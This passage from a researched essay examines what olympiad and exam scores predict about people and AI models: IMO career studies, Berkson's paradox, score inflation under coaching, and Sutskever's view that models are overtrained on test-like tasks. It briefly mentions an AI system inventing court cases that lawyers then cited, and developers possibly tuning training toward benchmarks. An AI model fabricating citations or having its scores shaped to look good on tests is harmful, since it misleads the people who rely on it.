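An exam score does not show that a model is as able as a medallist, because a medallist has abilities the exam never tested. Sühr and colleagues cite the American bar exam, which GPT-4 passed in a widely reported test. Most people would expect anyone who passes it to know not to invent a court case. A federal judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. There is no evidence that those lawyers had relied on an exam result, but they had trusted the system not to invent cases, as people can usually trust a qualified colleague.

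## What do contest scores predict about people?

Students with higher IMO scores are more likely to become research mathematicians, and the best of them win major scientific prizes far more often than graduates of leading universities do. The evidence comes mainly from two studies by economists. Neither can show whether contestants succeed because of what they learned for the contest or because of abilities and interests they already had.

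### The careers of 4,710 contestants

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO from 1981 to 2000. Participants scored 16 points on average. The researchers looked up each person's PhD in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run database, and their publications and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical research. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour, and who had won the Fields Medal, a famous prize for mathematicians aged 40 or under.

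The study began with the full list of contestants, so it avoided the main weakness of stories about famous medallists, which leave out the medallists nobody has heard of. It also compared contestants from the same country and allowed for the year, because countries with both strong olympiad teams and strong universities could otherwise have made the score look more predictive than it is.

| Outcome | Share of contestants | Change with each extra IMO point |
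|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage points |
| PhD in mathematics from one of ten top universities | 7% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 0.9% | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

A complete solution is worth seven points, and students who scored seven points higher were about seven percentage points more likely to earn a PhD. That is a big difference among students who were all among the best in their countries. Each extra point was also associated with about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations.

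Even so, the score poorly predicts what any one contestant will do. Score, country and year together explained about 15% of the variation in who took a mathematics PhD, and only 2% of the variation in who spoke at the Congress. Speaking there is such a rare honour, though, that it would be hard to predict from anything.

Each point scored on problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest, was associated with a 1.3 percentage point increase in the chance of a PhD, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four. The margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance, but points on the harder problems were also more predictive of Congress talks and Fields Medals. One possible explanation is that the easier problems mostly test whether a student has learned the olympiad curriculum. Another is that only the hard problems separate the very strongest students from other strong students.

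Most contestants did not become mathematicians, and nearly four in five have no PhD in the subject. Agarwal and Gaule also searched online for the 2,272 medallists. They found 24% working in academic mathematics, 13% elsewhere in academia and 18% in industry, but no online profile for nearly half.

The study measured success only in mathematics, so these figures don't mean that the others failed. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, won an IMO bronze medal, but a career like his would score close to zero on these measures.

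### Medallists and other mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who earned a mathematics PhD with about 89,000 other mathematics PhD graduates from 1990 to 2010, including about 9,000 from the ten top universities. On average, the medallists published more and were cited more than either the whole group or the graduates of the top universities, and gold medallists did best.

The gap was much larger for exceptional achievements than for routine ones. An IMO gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from a top-ten programme.

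That multiple is very imprecise, because fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 contestants won the medal. The age limit may also inflate it. In a later paper, Agarwal and colleagues point out that a prize for people aged 40 or under may favour those who show promise early, as a contest for teenagers does. Contest medallists' lead in publications and citations is much more certain, because it is based on hundreds of people.

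### Does the medal itself help?

A medal might improve someone's career even if the score were unrelated to ability, because it could impress a university's admissions office or encourage a hesitant student to study mathematics.

In their online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, a student with 30 points won gold and a student with 29 won silver. Two such students are probably about equally good at mathematics, and neither knew the cut-off during the exam, but only one can write "gold medal" on an application. If medals themselves help careers, career outcomes should jump at the cut-off by more than one extra point would normally predict.

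Agarwal and Gaule found no such jump. Across all three medal colours, a better medal was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point higher chance of earning a PhD. The margin of error was about five points either way, so a modest benefit is still possible. For gold alone, the margin was about 30 points, too wide to support any conclusion.

Students who just made the bronze cut-off were 11 percentage points *less* likely to take a PhD than those who just missed it, a statistically significant difference. A bronze medal seems unlikely to put anyone off mathematics, and the appendix contains a dozen estimates of this kind, so this result may well be chance.

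This test separates the effect of the award from the effect of whatever earned the points, but not talent from training, because students on both sides of a cut-off have plenty of both. Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate the two. They use "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, which they say could come from innate ability, practice or both.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

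Contestants with the same score had very different academic outcomes depending on their country's income level. About 26% of those from high-income countries earned a mathematics PhD. At equal scores, contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn one, produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

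The 34% and 56% are approximations that are a little too large. Agarwal and Gaule added one to each person's publication count before taking the logarithm, so that they could include people who had published nothing, and then read the difference in logarithms as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 29% and 43%. Since most contestants never became mathematicians, much of the gap probably reflects who entered the profession rather than how productive its members were.

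Agarwal and Gaule consider several explanations. Students in poorer countries may enter contests less for love of mathematics than to get into a good university. They may also train more heavily for the IMO, so the same score would indicate less mathematical ability. Or they may be just as able, but have worse universities and face more pressure to take a well-paid job.

The training explanation matters most for interpreting scores, but Agarwal and Gaule doubt it. They acknowledge that students from poorer countries may have stronger incentives to do well, but presume that rich countries have better training camps and materials. Contestants from low-income countries scored about three points higher on average than those from high-income countries. This could reflect heavier training, but many of the poorest countries send no team, so the ones that do may be unusually committed. The study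 has no data on how long each contestant trained, so it can't confirm or rule out the training explanation.

The explanation based on opportunity has more support. *The Economics of Talent* (2025), an issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, suggests that medallists from low-income countries may lack access to top universities, institutional support and global networks. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which IMO medallists who moved to the United States were more productive, and many medallists could not afford to study where they wanted. Those who move may already be more ambitious, so moving may not explain all of the difference.

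Whatever the cause, the same score on the same exam predicted different careers for different groups of teenagers. What a score predicts depends on what happens to people after the exam as well as on what they could do during it.

Forecasts can also go out of date. A blogger's count in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?* suggests that 75–95% of gold medallists in the late 1990s went on to a PhD, but only 60–80% of those in the early 2010s did. The blogger isn't sure why, but thinks better jobs in technology and quantitative finance may be part of the reason. If so, a gold medal is now a weaker predictor of a research career, though today's medallists may be just as good at mathematics.

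### Five olympiads and the major prizes

Agarwal and colleagues later extended the work to five international olympiads, in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They listed 2,124 people who had won at least one of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023, and checked which of them had taken part in an olympiad. They also counted how many of the top 100 scorers in each of the 2000 olympiads had gone on to a PhD in any subject.

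| Olympiad | Prize-winning alumni, 2010–2023 | Top 100 scorers in 2000 who took a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | About 88 | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | 48% |

Olympiad participants made up 5% of all the prizewinners, and IMO participants won nearly 13% of the mathematics prizes. One in 56 IMO gold medallists won a major prize, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists. Of the ten leading universities in the comparison, Caltech had the highest rate, with one in 862 undergraduate alumni winning a major prize.

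These comparisons somewhat favour the medallists, because the university figures include undergraduates in every subject, many of whom never meant to become scientists. A comparison with people who studied mathematics at those universities would be fairer, but the paper doesn't include one.

The exact multiples also depend on the researchers' choices. In the abstract of a September 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues report that olympiad medallists win 10% of the most prestigious prizes, at 20 times the rate of top-university graduates. The earlier version gave 5% and 10 times. The figure for IMO gold medallists rose from about 2% to 3%. Both versions support the same broad conclusion, but no particular multiple is reliable. Agarwal and Gaule belong to the Global Talent Fund, which published the revision, and the paper recommends using olympiad results more widely to award scholarships.

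The differences between subjects are harder to explain. Top scorers in chemistry took PhDs as often as those in mathematics, so the chemistry olympiad seems to identify future scientists reasonably well, though not future prizewinners. Top scorers in informatics took fewer PhDs, but informatics medallists won prizes at about ten times the rate of university alumni.

IMO participants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics participants won in any field. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore not satisfied with the explanation that success in laboratory science may depend more on equipment and luck. They suggest that mathematics problems may test a kind of reasoning useful across the sciences. They also suggest that mathematics contests attract more students because they need only pen and paper, so the medallists have beaten stronger competition.

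Timing could be another reason, at least in biology. The biology olympiad began in 1990, so even its oldest alumni were in their early fifties when the prize data ended, and many scientists win major prizes later than that. Timing is a weaker explanation for the chemistry result, because that olympiad began in 1968.

Lacking a medal predicts much less about a person than having one. People who had never taken part in the IMO won about seven in eight of the mathematics prizes. Some grew up before the contest was widespread, and others had no chance to enter or no interest in competing. Historically, women have made up less than 10% of IMO participants.

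### Peter Norvig's remark about programming contests

By contrast, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, made the well-known claim in a talk that winning programming contests had been "a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in Zliobaite's *Berksons paradox*, 2015). He suggested that winners are used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, while people who slow down and make sure things are right do better on the job.

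The result came from a machine-learning model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to find which facts about employees predicted good performance. The model was trained only on data about people Google had hired, and that alone could have made contest success look harmful.

Suppose 100 programmers apply for a job that careful programmers do best. Half of the applicants have won contests, and these winners are somewhat more likely to be careful than the others. The company is impressed by contests and hires every winner, but it hires other applicants only if they are careful.

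| | Careful | Not careful | Share who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who have won contests | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Other applicants | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Hired contest winners | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Other hires | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Winning a contest is a good sign among applicants but a bad one among employees, because the employees who hadn't won one had to be careful to get hired. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It means that the company gave contests too much weight, not that contests make people careless or that the company should reject winners.

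A simulation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) produces the same reversal with continuous scores. When the simulated company hired perfectly, contest skill and job performance correlated at almost 0.2 among the people it hired. When it put too much weight on contests, the correlation became negative, and reducing the weight made it positive again.

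Google may have overvalued programming contests in the early 2000s. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's own contest, Code Jam, argues in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) that it did. Furrow got an internship at Google after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience.

Furrow also criticises the model for giving the winner of a major international contest the same label as someone who had lost an uncompetitive regional round, which meant it measured participation rather than winning. Many of the facts it used were also correlated with each other, so the score for any single fact could be misleading. Furrow once worked on a model that predicted clicks on advertisements. In that model, the predicted chance of a click could fall when the user and advertiser were both in Germany, possibly because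 another feature, a German word in the advertisement, had already raised it by more.

Norvig made a similar observation about interviews. According to an extract from the book *Coders at Work* in *Interviewing* (2010), one of the best predictors of success at Google was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. Presumably the low score didn't itself make anyone better at the job. Candidates who received one must have been impressive in some other way, or Google wouldn't have hired them.

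Norvig later withdrew the claim about contests, explaining that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and vanished when the team gathered more data. He concluded that if you examine enough rare characteristics, some will show a spurious correlation, and you can make up a story to explain it. So there may never have been a negative effect for Berkson's paradox to explain. But the lack of a correlation among Google's employees doesn't show that contests predict nothing about applicants, because selection in hiring can hide a positive relationship as well as reverse it.

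Selection also affects the IMO studies, but it probably makes the link between scores and careers look weaker than it is. Doctoral programmes, like employers, choose people for several qualities. If a medal helps some students get in with an otherwise weaker record, medallists should do worse than their fellow graduates. Agarwal and Gaule found that they did better, so this kind of selection can't explain their lead and may have made it look smaller. Everyone at the IMO has also done very well in earlier contests, so scores would probably predict careers better in a group that included ordinary students.

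### How research differs from a contest

Many mathematicians warn students that olympiads are very unlike research. IMO contestants know that every problem has a solution and that a well-trained teenager can find it in a few hours, which lets them rule out approaches that need advanced theory or months of calculation. Researchers often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true.

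Contestants also work without the books and colleagues that researchers can use. An exam with six fixed problems can't test whether someone can choose a question that is interesting, unsolved and within reach, as a researcher has to, or invent the new concepts that may be needed to state it properly.

Contests and research also use different mathematics, since the IMO excludes most university-level concepts. Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, argues that they differ in more fundamental ways, unrelated to subject matter. In a companion chapter, *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?*, Smirnov (2011) uses examples to show both similarities and differences. The examples involve arrangements of numbers or colours on graphs (networks of points and lines) and games played with them. Such games sound like olympiad problems, but they also lead to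 research topics such as the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism.

In an older advice page, *On requests for career advice*, Terence Tao tells students not to expect research problems to have the "cut-and-dried, neat flavour" of olympiad problems. Someone with olympiad training may be able to finish individual steps quickly, but most of the work is reading the literature, applying known techniques, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples. A problem generally takes months, and months can pass without visible progress.

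On this account, olympiad skill is useful in research but covers only a small part of it. The size of that part probably depends on the field. Khovanova and Stanley (2009), in *Problem Solving and Research*, note that some famous problem solvers, including IMO gold medallists, became "not-so-famous mathematicians". But they add that many mathematicians continue to solve problems as their form of research, and give Paul Erdős as an example.

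In *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, a collection of quotations, William Thurston compares mathematics contests to spelling bees. There is some overlap between good spellers and good writers, but a spelling bee would be a poor way to choose a novelist. The comparison is a useful warning against treating contests as a test of research ability. It probably understates the connection, though, because a mathematician who can't find proofs will struggle to do research, whereas a writer can leave spelling to an editor.

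Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, agrees that olympiads and research are very different, but wishes people would stop saying so. He recalls a forum discussion in which someone responded to praise of an outstanding contestant by saying that the contestant still couldn't solve "most of the problems worth asking". That was presumably true, but it was also true of nearly every other student his age, including those who had never entered a contest.

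The mathematicians' and economists' claims are compatible. The mathematicians are describing two activities, while the economists are asking whether the same people tend to be good at both. They can be, even if the activities have little in common, because both may depend on intelligence, persistence and a love of mathematics.

### Correlation is not transfer

Olympiad training may transfer to research, which would help explain the link between scores and careers. The link could also arise without any transfer, if students who would have become good mathematicians anyway also do well at olympiads. Agarwal and colleagues leave the question open and say there is even less evidence about the value of training than about the value of medals.

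In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics or independent study. National olympiad organisations had nominated the students. The trial can show whether the course helps students learn, but finding out whether that learning transfers to research would take much longer, because researchers would have to follow both groups into their careers. In the 1981–2000 study, 90% of the eventual mathematics PhDs took up to 13 years after the IMO to finish their doctorates.

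A university choosing between two applicants may not need to know whether olympiad training makes people better mathematicians. If IMO scores predict who will do good research, they can help with the choice either way. A government deciding whether to pay for more olympiad training does need to know, because training could raise students' scores without leading to any more research.

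## Does heavy preparation make a score less informative?

Two students with the same contest score may have very different prospects if one of them practised far more than the other. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, used such a pair to explain why AI models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed to lag far behind, which had puzzled him.

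### Sutskever's two students

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described two students who take up competitive programming. The first wants to be the best and practises for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorising every technique. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second.

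Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so. Developers collect every programming contest problem they can find, generate variations, and train on all of them. After that much preparation, he argues, there is little reason to expect the skill to carry over to other work. He suspects that developers also unintentionally make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests, because they want a new model's results to look good.

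Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people simply have "it", and recalled a fellow undergraduate who did. Patel then suggested that pretraining might itself be the 10,000 hours, which a model gets without separate practice because the material is already somewhere in its training text. If so, a model that needs little extra training for a contest may look like the second student only because nobody counted its earlier practice.

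Sutskever's reply didn't really settle this. He said pretraining is useful because there is so much data and developers don't have to choose it carefully, but that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that data. He doubted that pretraining has any human counterpart. When Patel suggested childhood, Sutskever saw some similarity, but said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model sees and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply.

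Patel's suggestion makes it harder to find a model that resembles the second student, but the comparison is still unfavourable to the models. If pretraining counts as practice, they have all practised even more than Sutskever supposed.

The story is a thought experiment, and Patel answered from intuition. His intuition could be right because contest practice is useless in a career, or because the second student must be more talented to have done so well with so little practice. A simple model separates the two reasons.

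### The argument as a formula

Suppose a contest score *S* has three parts:

S = A + P + e

*A* is general ability, *P* is the points gained from preparation, and *e* is luck. We measure each part relative to the average entrant, so each averages zero, and we assume the three are independent. Because *P* is measured in points rather than hours, 10,000 hours of practice need not add a hundred times as much as 100 hours.

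Later performance *Y*, such as success in a career, depends on ability and on whatever part of the preparation carries over:

Y = A + cP

Here *c* is the share of the score gain from preparation that carries over beyond the contest, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Someone who knows both *S* and *P* can subtract one from the other. The remainder, S − P, equals A + e, which is ability mixed with luck. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of ability is a fixed fraction *r* of that remainder:

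r = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(e))

Var stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs between entrants. The less luck matters, the closer *r* is to 1. Adding the part of the preparation that transfers gives the forecast, which is the average later performance of people with that score and that preparation:

E[Y | S, P] = r(S − P) + cP = rS + (c − r)P

At equal scores, more preparation therefore lowers the forecast only if *c* is less than *r*.

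For example, suppose Var(A) is 1 and Var(e) is 0.5, so *r* is 2/3. Two students both score 3, but one gained 2 points from preparation and the other gained 0.5.

| Share of the gain that transfers (*c*) | Forecast for the student with P = 2 | Forecast for the student with P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.17 |

If none of the gain from preparation transfers, the lightly prepared student is forecast to do much better later. The two forecasts are equal when two-thirds of the gain transfers, and above that the heavily prepared student is forecast to do better. This is because one-third of the points that didn't come from preparation are expected to be luck, which doesn't carry over, so points from preparation are worth more later if over two-thirds of them transfer.

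The formula compares two people with the same score. It doesn't predict the effect of one person practising more, because that would also raise the person's score. Each extra point of preparation adds *c* to a person's later performance, so practice helps whenever *c* is above zero. If *c* were 1/3, practice would help, but we would still expect a heavily practised student to do worse later than a lightly practised one with the same score. Sutskever's story therefore gives no reason to think that the 10,000 hours harmed the first student.

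The two students in the story also may not have had equal scores, since the first became one of the best while the second did really well. In the example above, if none of the gain transferred, the heavily prepared student would need to score 1.5 points more than the other to have the same forecast. If a third of the gain transferred, a lead of 0.75 points would be enough.

Usually nobody knows *P*, so the forecast has to rely on the score alone. Even then, heavy preparation doesn't necessarily make the score less informative. If preparation gave everyone the same number of extra points, the scores would predict later performance as well as before. Preparation can weaken the prediction only if it varies. With the variances above and equal preparation, the correlation between score and later performance is 0.82. If preparation varies as much as ability does, the correlation falls to 0.63 when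 none of the preparation transfers and rises to 0.89 when all of it does.

So the answer depends on *c*, and *c* is an empirical matter.

### Gains that vanish on another test

Education researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the skill the test is supposed to measure. Koretz, Linn and colleagues looked for it in a large, poor American school district that published its schools' results (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

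Until 1986 the district used a standard multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The scores below are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Year | Maths test | Score of the median school |
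|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores fell when Test B was introduced and recovered within a few years. But on the old test, which the schools had stopped preparing for, pupils did worse than those of four years earlier. Anyone looking only at Test B would have concluded that maths teaching had improved a lot.

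The 1990 result on Test C drops to about 3.7 when compared with a more recent national sample, like the one used for Test B. The district's pupils had also scored 3.7 on Test B when that test was new to them. If we treat the two scales as equivalent, three years of preparation raised scores on the familiar test by six months but didn't raise scores on an unfamiliar one. That would put *c* close to zero, even though the later performance here was another multiple-choice test in the same subject.

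Pupils might not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another sample of pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official test. The median maths score differed from the official result by no more than a month of schooling. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small drop in scores from low effort, but probably not a drop of six months.

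That check also makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation, because the pupils could handle new questions as long as they were Test B questions. In AI terms, the schools seem to have trained on the test task, which a search for leaked questions would not have detected.

The researchers also wrote their own maths test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. They used results from two other districts to adjust for the harder format. Pupils still scored seven months lower than on Test B.

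The results for reading were less consistent. The median pupil who took both tests got the same grade equivalent on each. But reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain to carry over to the other test.

*Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the evidence is thin and that this study didn't identify the district or the tests. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the two tests matched. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get access, and another district still withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared political trouble. Anonymity doesn't explain why the same pupils did so much worse on one maths test than on another, though a difference in content might explain part of the gap.

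### Do coached students' scores still predict?

*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies and confirmed that test preparation raises scores. Far fewer researchers have checked whether the higher scores still predict what they used to.

Coaching could raise or lower a test's predictive validity. The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* divides applicants by whether they score above the cut-off for admission and whether they would succeed once admitted. When coaching lifts an applicant over the cut-off, the test becomes more accurate if the applicant then succeeds and less accurate if they fail.

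In *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, Allalouf and Ben Shakhar review several studies in which brief practice made scores slightly more predictive. In one, about an hour of coaching raised the scores of 4,559 pupils on a reasoning test by at least half a standard deviation. Their new scores matched their school results and their teachers' judgments a little better than the old ones. Most of these pupils had never seen such a test, so their first scores partly reflected differences in how quickly they worked out what to do, and coaching all of them removed those differences.

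Long courses may have a different effect. A 1965 study followed students from intensive preparatory programmes into military academies and selective colleges. Their scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average. Students from the programmes with the largest gains did worse in their first year than their scores predicted. In the formula's terms, *c* was below *r* for those programmes. Of these studies, this one is the most similar to olympiad training in length and intensity, but the students weren't assigned to programmes at random.

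Allalouf and Ben Shakhar randomly assigned 366 Israeli students to take a 40-hour course either before or after a second sitting of the national university entrance test. The course raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlation between test scores and students' average in their school-leaving exams rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the coached group and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the uncoached group. They also found no statistically significant bias against uncoached students, and concluded that their results refute the claim that coaching damages the test.

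This conclusion is too strong. We can't learn much about *c* from the correlations within the coached group, because coaching that gives everyone similar gains leaves correlations unchanged even if none of the gain transfers. The test for bias is more relevant, since it compares coached and uncoached students with equal scores. If none of the gain had transferred, the coached students' exam averages should have been about 1.5 points lower than those of uncoached students with the same score. The published group averages imply a gap of almost exactly that size. But the final analysis included only 274 students, so the margin of error is wide enough that the true gap could also be zero.

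Even a precise estimate of the gap would have been hard to interpret. Some of the school-leaving exams took place before the course, so coaching couldn't have affected them. The researchers also offered the course to the uncoached group after the second test, so any benefit could have shown up in both groups' later exams. The trial shows that 40 hours of coaching did not destroy the test's predictive value, but it can't show how much of the gain was real.

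Results for people who simply retake a test also conflict. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. On the second attempt, scores depended less on general ability and more on memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome the test was supposed to predict.

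American college admissions show the opposite pattern. Mattern and Radunzel (2019), in *Does Superscoring Increase Subgroup Differences?*, describe a study that compared students who had the same ACT score but had taken the test a different number of times. Among students whose most recent score was 23, those who had taken the test once got first-year college grades 0.20 points lower than predicted, while those who had taken it four or more times got grades 0.26 points higher than predicted. If repeated attempts had raised scores only through luck and familiarity, the frequent retakers should have done worse than predicted.

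Some colleges combine a student's best section results from different test dates into a "superscore". ACT (2020) reports that superscores had a correlation of 0.41 with first-year grades, compared with 0.39 for a student's average score. The difference is tiny, and ACT has a commercial interest in retesting, but there is no sign here that counting only the best results, which might seem to reward luck, made scores less predictive of first-year grades.

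The two tests may differ because of what people learn by preparing for them. The ACT covers school subjects, so someone who revises algebra for it also gains knowledge they can use at college. A test of general ability has no syllabus, and candidates who prepare for it may learn little except how to take it. The IMO is more like the ACT in this respect, because contestants learn combinatorics and number theory when they prepare.

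### Near and far transfer

The value of *c* also depends on which later performance we have in mind. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry, which would be near transfer, or at Chinese, which would be far transfer.

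One analysis combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 21,968 participants who had trained with memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise. Training improved performance on tasks similar to those practised (near transfer). The average gain on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations at first, but it fell to zero when the researchers corrected for unpublished studies and kept only comparisons with people who had done some other activity. The small initial gain seems to have come from taking part in something and expecting it to help.

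For chess, only three samples met the stricter standard. These programmes were also fairly short, and a few months of lessons are a poor guide to what 10,000 hours might do. Still, we shouldn't assume that years of olympiad problems make a student better at everything that requires thought.

A career in mathematics is much closer to contest work. Both use proof-writing, number theory and the habit of testing small cases, so *c* could be well above zero for research in combinatorics and close to zero for running a company. Similarly, competitive programming may help someone who designs algorithms more than someone who maintains a large program with a team.

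### The case for the student who practised more

People acquire most of the skill they later use through practice, which Sutskever's question presents as a way to make up for a lack of talent. It can also be that, but most patients would still choose a highly practiced surgeon over one who had become fairly good after 100 hours. A student with 10,000 hours of programming has seen programs fail in thousands of ways, and much of that knowledge may be useful at work even if contests never reward it, so *c* could be greater than 1.

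Research on young performers supports this view. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) cites studies with more than 1.1 million participants, mostly young people and others below the top level. Those who performed better early on and practised more in their own discipline generally did better later.

The same review found that world-class adults had often practised less in their own discipline than their nearest rivals. It also reports that chess players in the world's top three had slightly lower ratings at 14 than players who ended up ranked fourth to tenth, though this comparison involved only 24 players. These findings seem to favour Sutskever's second student, who practised less.

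Critics of the finding object to how researchers select their subjects. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar point about expertise research in general.

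Güllich and colleagues anticipated some statistical objections, arguing that neither a narrow range of performance nor the tendency of extreme results to become less extreme would explain a negative relationship. In a simple linear model, selection can produce one only if early success also helped people get into the elite group, perhaps through a scholarship or a place in a squad. Choosing people purely for their adult results would weaken the relationship without reversing it. The reviewers mostly chose people by adult results, so Nivard's objection may explain less of the finding than it seems to.

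Even if the finding holds among the elite, young athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones, according to the review. A recruiter who avoided everyone with a record of heavy practice and early success would miss many very good candidates.

The formula also leaves out character, because it assumes that only ability and preparation matter and that the two are independent. Someone who chooses to practise for 10,000 hours is probably unusually persistent and interested in the subject, and both traits help in a career. Mattern and Radunzel suggest this as an explanation for the ACT results. Students who give up several Saturdays to retake a test may also be the ones who ask questions in class and visit professors during office hours.

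They present this as a hypothesis, and family background is an obvious alternative explanation. In the 2018 graduating class, 62% of students whose parents had studied beyond a bachelor's degree retook the test, compared with 36% of those whose parents hadn't gone to college.

We can add persistence to the formula. Suppose that for each point of preparation, people tend to have enough extra persistence to add *k* to their later performance. The forecast becomes:

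E[Y | S, P] = rS + (c + k − r)P

In the earlier example, the two students have the same forecast if a third of the preparation gain transfers and *k* is 1/3. If able students tend to practise more, less transfer is enough to make their forecasts equal.

A university choosing between the two students needs only the sum of *c* and *k*, but a government deciding whether to pay for more training needs *c* by itself. The study of IMO contestants' careers didn't record training time, so it couldn't estimate either number.

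Given the human evidence, Sutskever's intuition is reasonable for short-term drilling aimed at one test, but much less certain for years of voluntary work on a rich subject, which is what his first student did.

### Which assumptions fail for AI systems

The argument about persistence is the best defence of the heavily practised student, but it doesn't apply to models. The developer decides how many problems to train a model on, so heavy preparation reflects the developer's budget and priorities, and *k* has no obvious counterpart for models.

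Ability and preparation are also much harder to separate in a model. A student brings some ability to the first day of olympiad training, but a model can do almost nothing before training begins. The model may learn both general reasoning and contest technique from a forum thread about an old IMO problem in its pretraining data. An evaluator could count only the later, deliberate contest training as *P*, but this would leave out Patel's free practice. Counting all of pretraining as *P* would leave almost nothing to call *A*.

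Preparation and general ability are also probably related across models. A company that can afford a huge collection of olympiad problems can probably also afford a larger and more capable general model. If so, heavy preparation may be a sign of high general ability. For a narrow system such as AlphaGeometry 2, however, it is a sign of low general ability.

The value of *r* for people doesn't carry over to AI models either, because it describes a population. Researchers can estimate how much IMO contestants differ in ability because hundreds enter each year. This is harder for models, since they come from a handful of companies and many are versions of one another. Evaluators can also run a model many times on many problems, which removes most of the luck from its score. If Var(e) fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in the earlier example, *r* would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. Heavy preparation would then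 count against the model unless almost all of the preparation gain transferred.

The formula treats the score as a sum, but IMO scores are capped at 42, so subtracting a model's preparation from a perfect score gives only a minimum for what remains. The formula also leaves out exam conditions, such as the hundreds of attempts that some systems make at each problem.

Finally, the formula uses the same value of *c* for every entrant and every amount of practice. This is doubtful even for people, whose returns from practice diminish. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar cite an estimate that the first 20 hours of coaching add a fifth of a standard deviation to SAT maths scores, and that doubling this gain takes about 120 hours. AlphaProof practised on some 80 million formal statements. No human study includes anyone who practised that much or in that way, so we can't use those studies to determine how much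 of the gain from such practice would transfer.

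## What do models' contest scores predict?

Researchers can study transfer more directly in AI models than in people. They can make two copies of a model, train only one on mathematics, and give both the same tests in other subjects. Because the copies were identical before the training, any difference in their scores comes from the training or from chance.

### Maths training and other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a downloadable model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 maths problems. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's worked solutions and trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

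The table shows some of the results, as percentages. The AIME is the American exam between the AMC 12 and the USAMO.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
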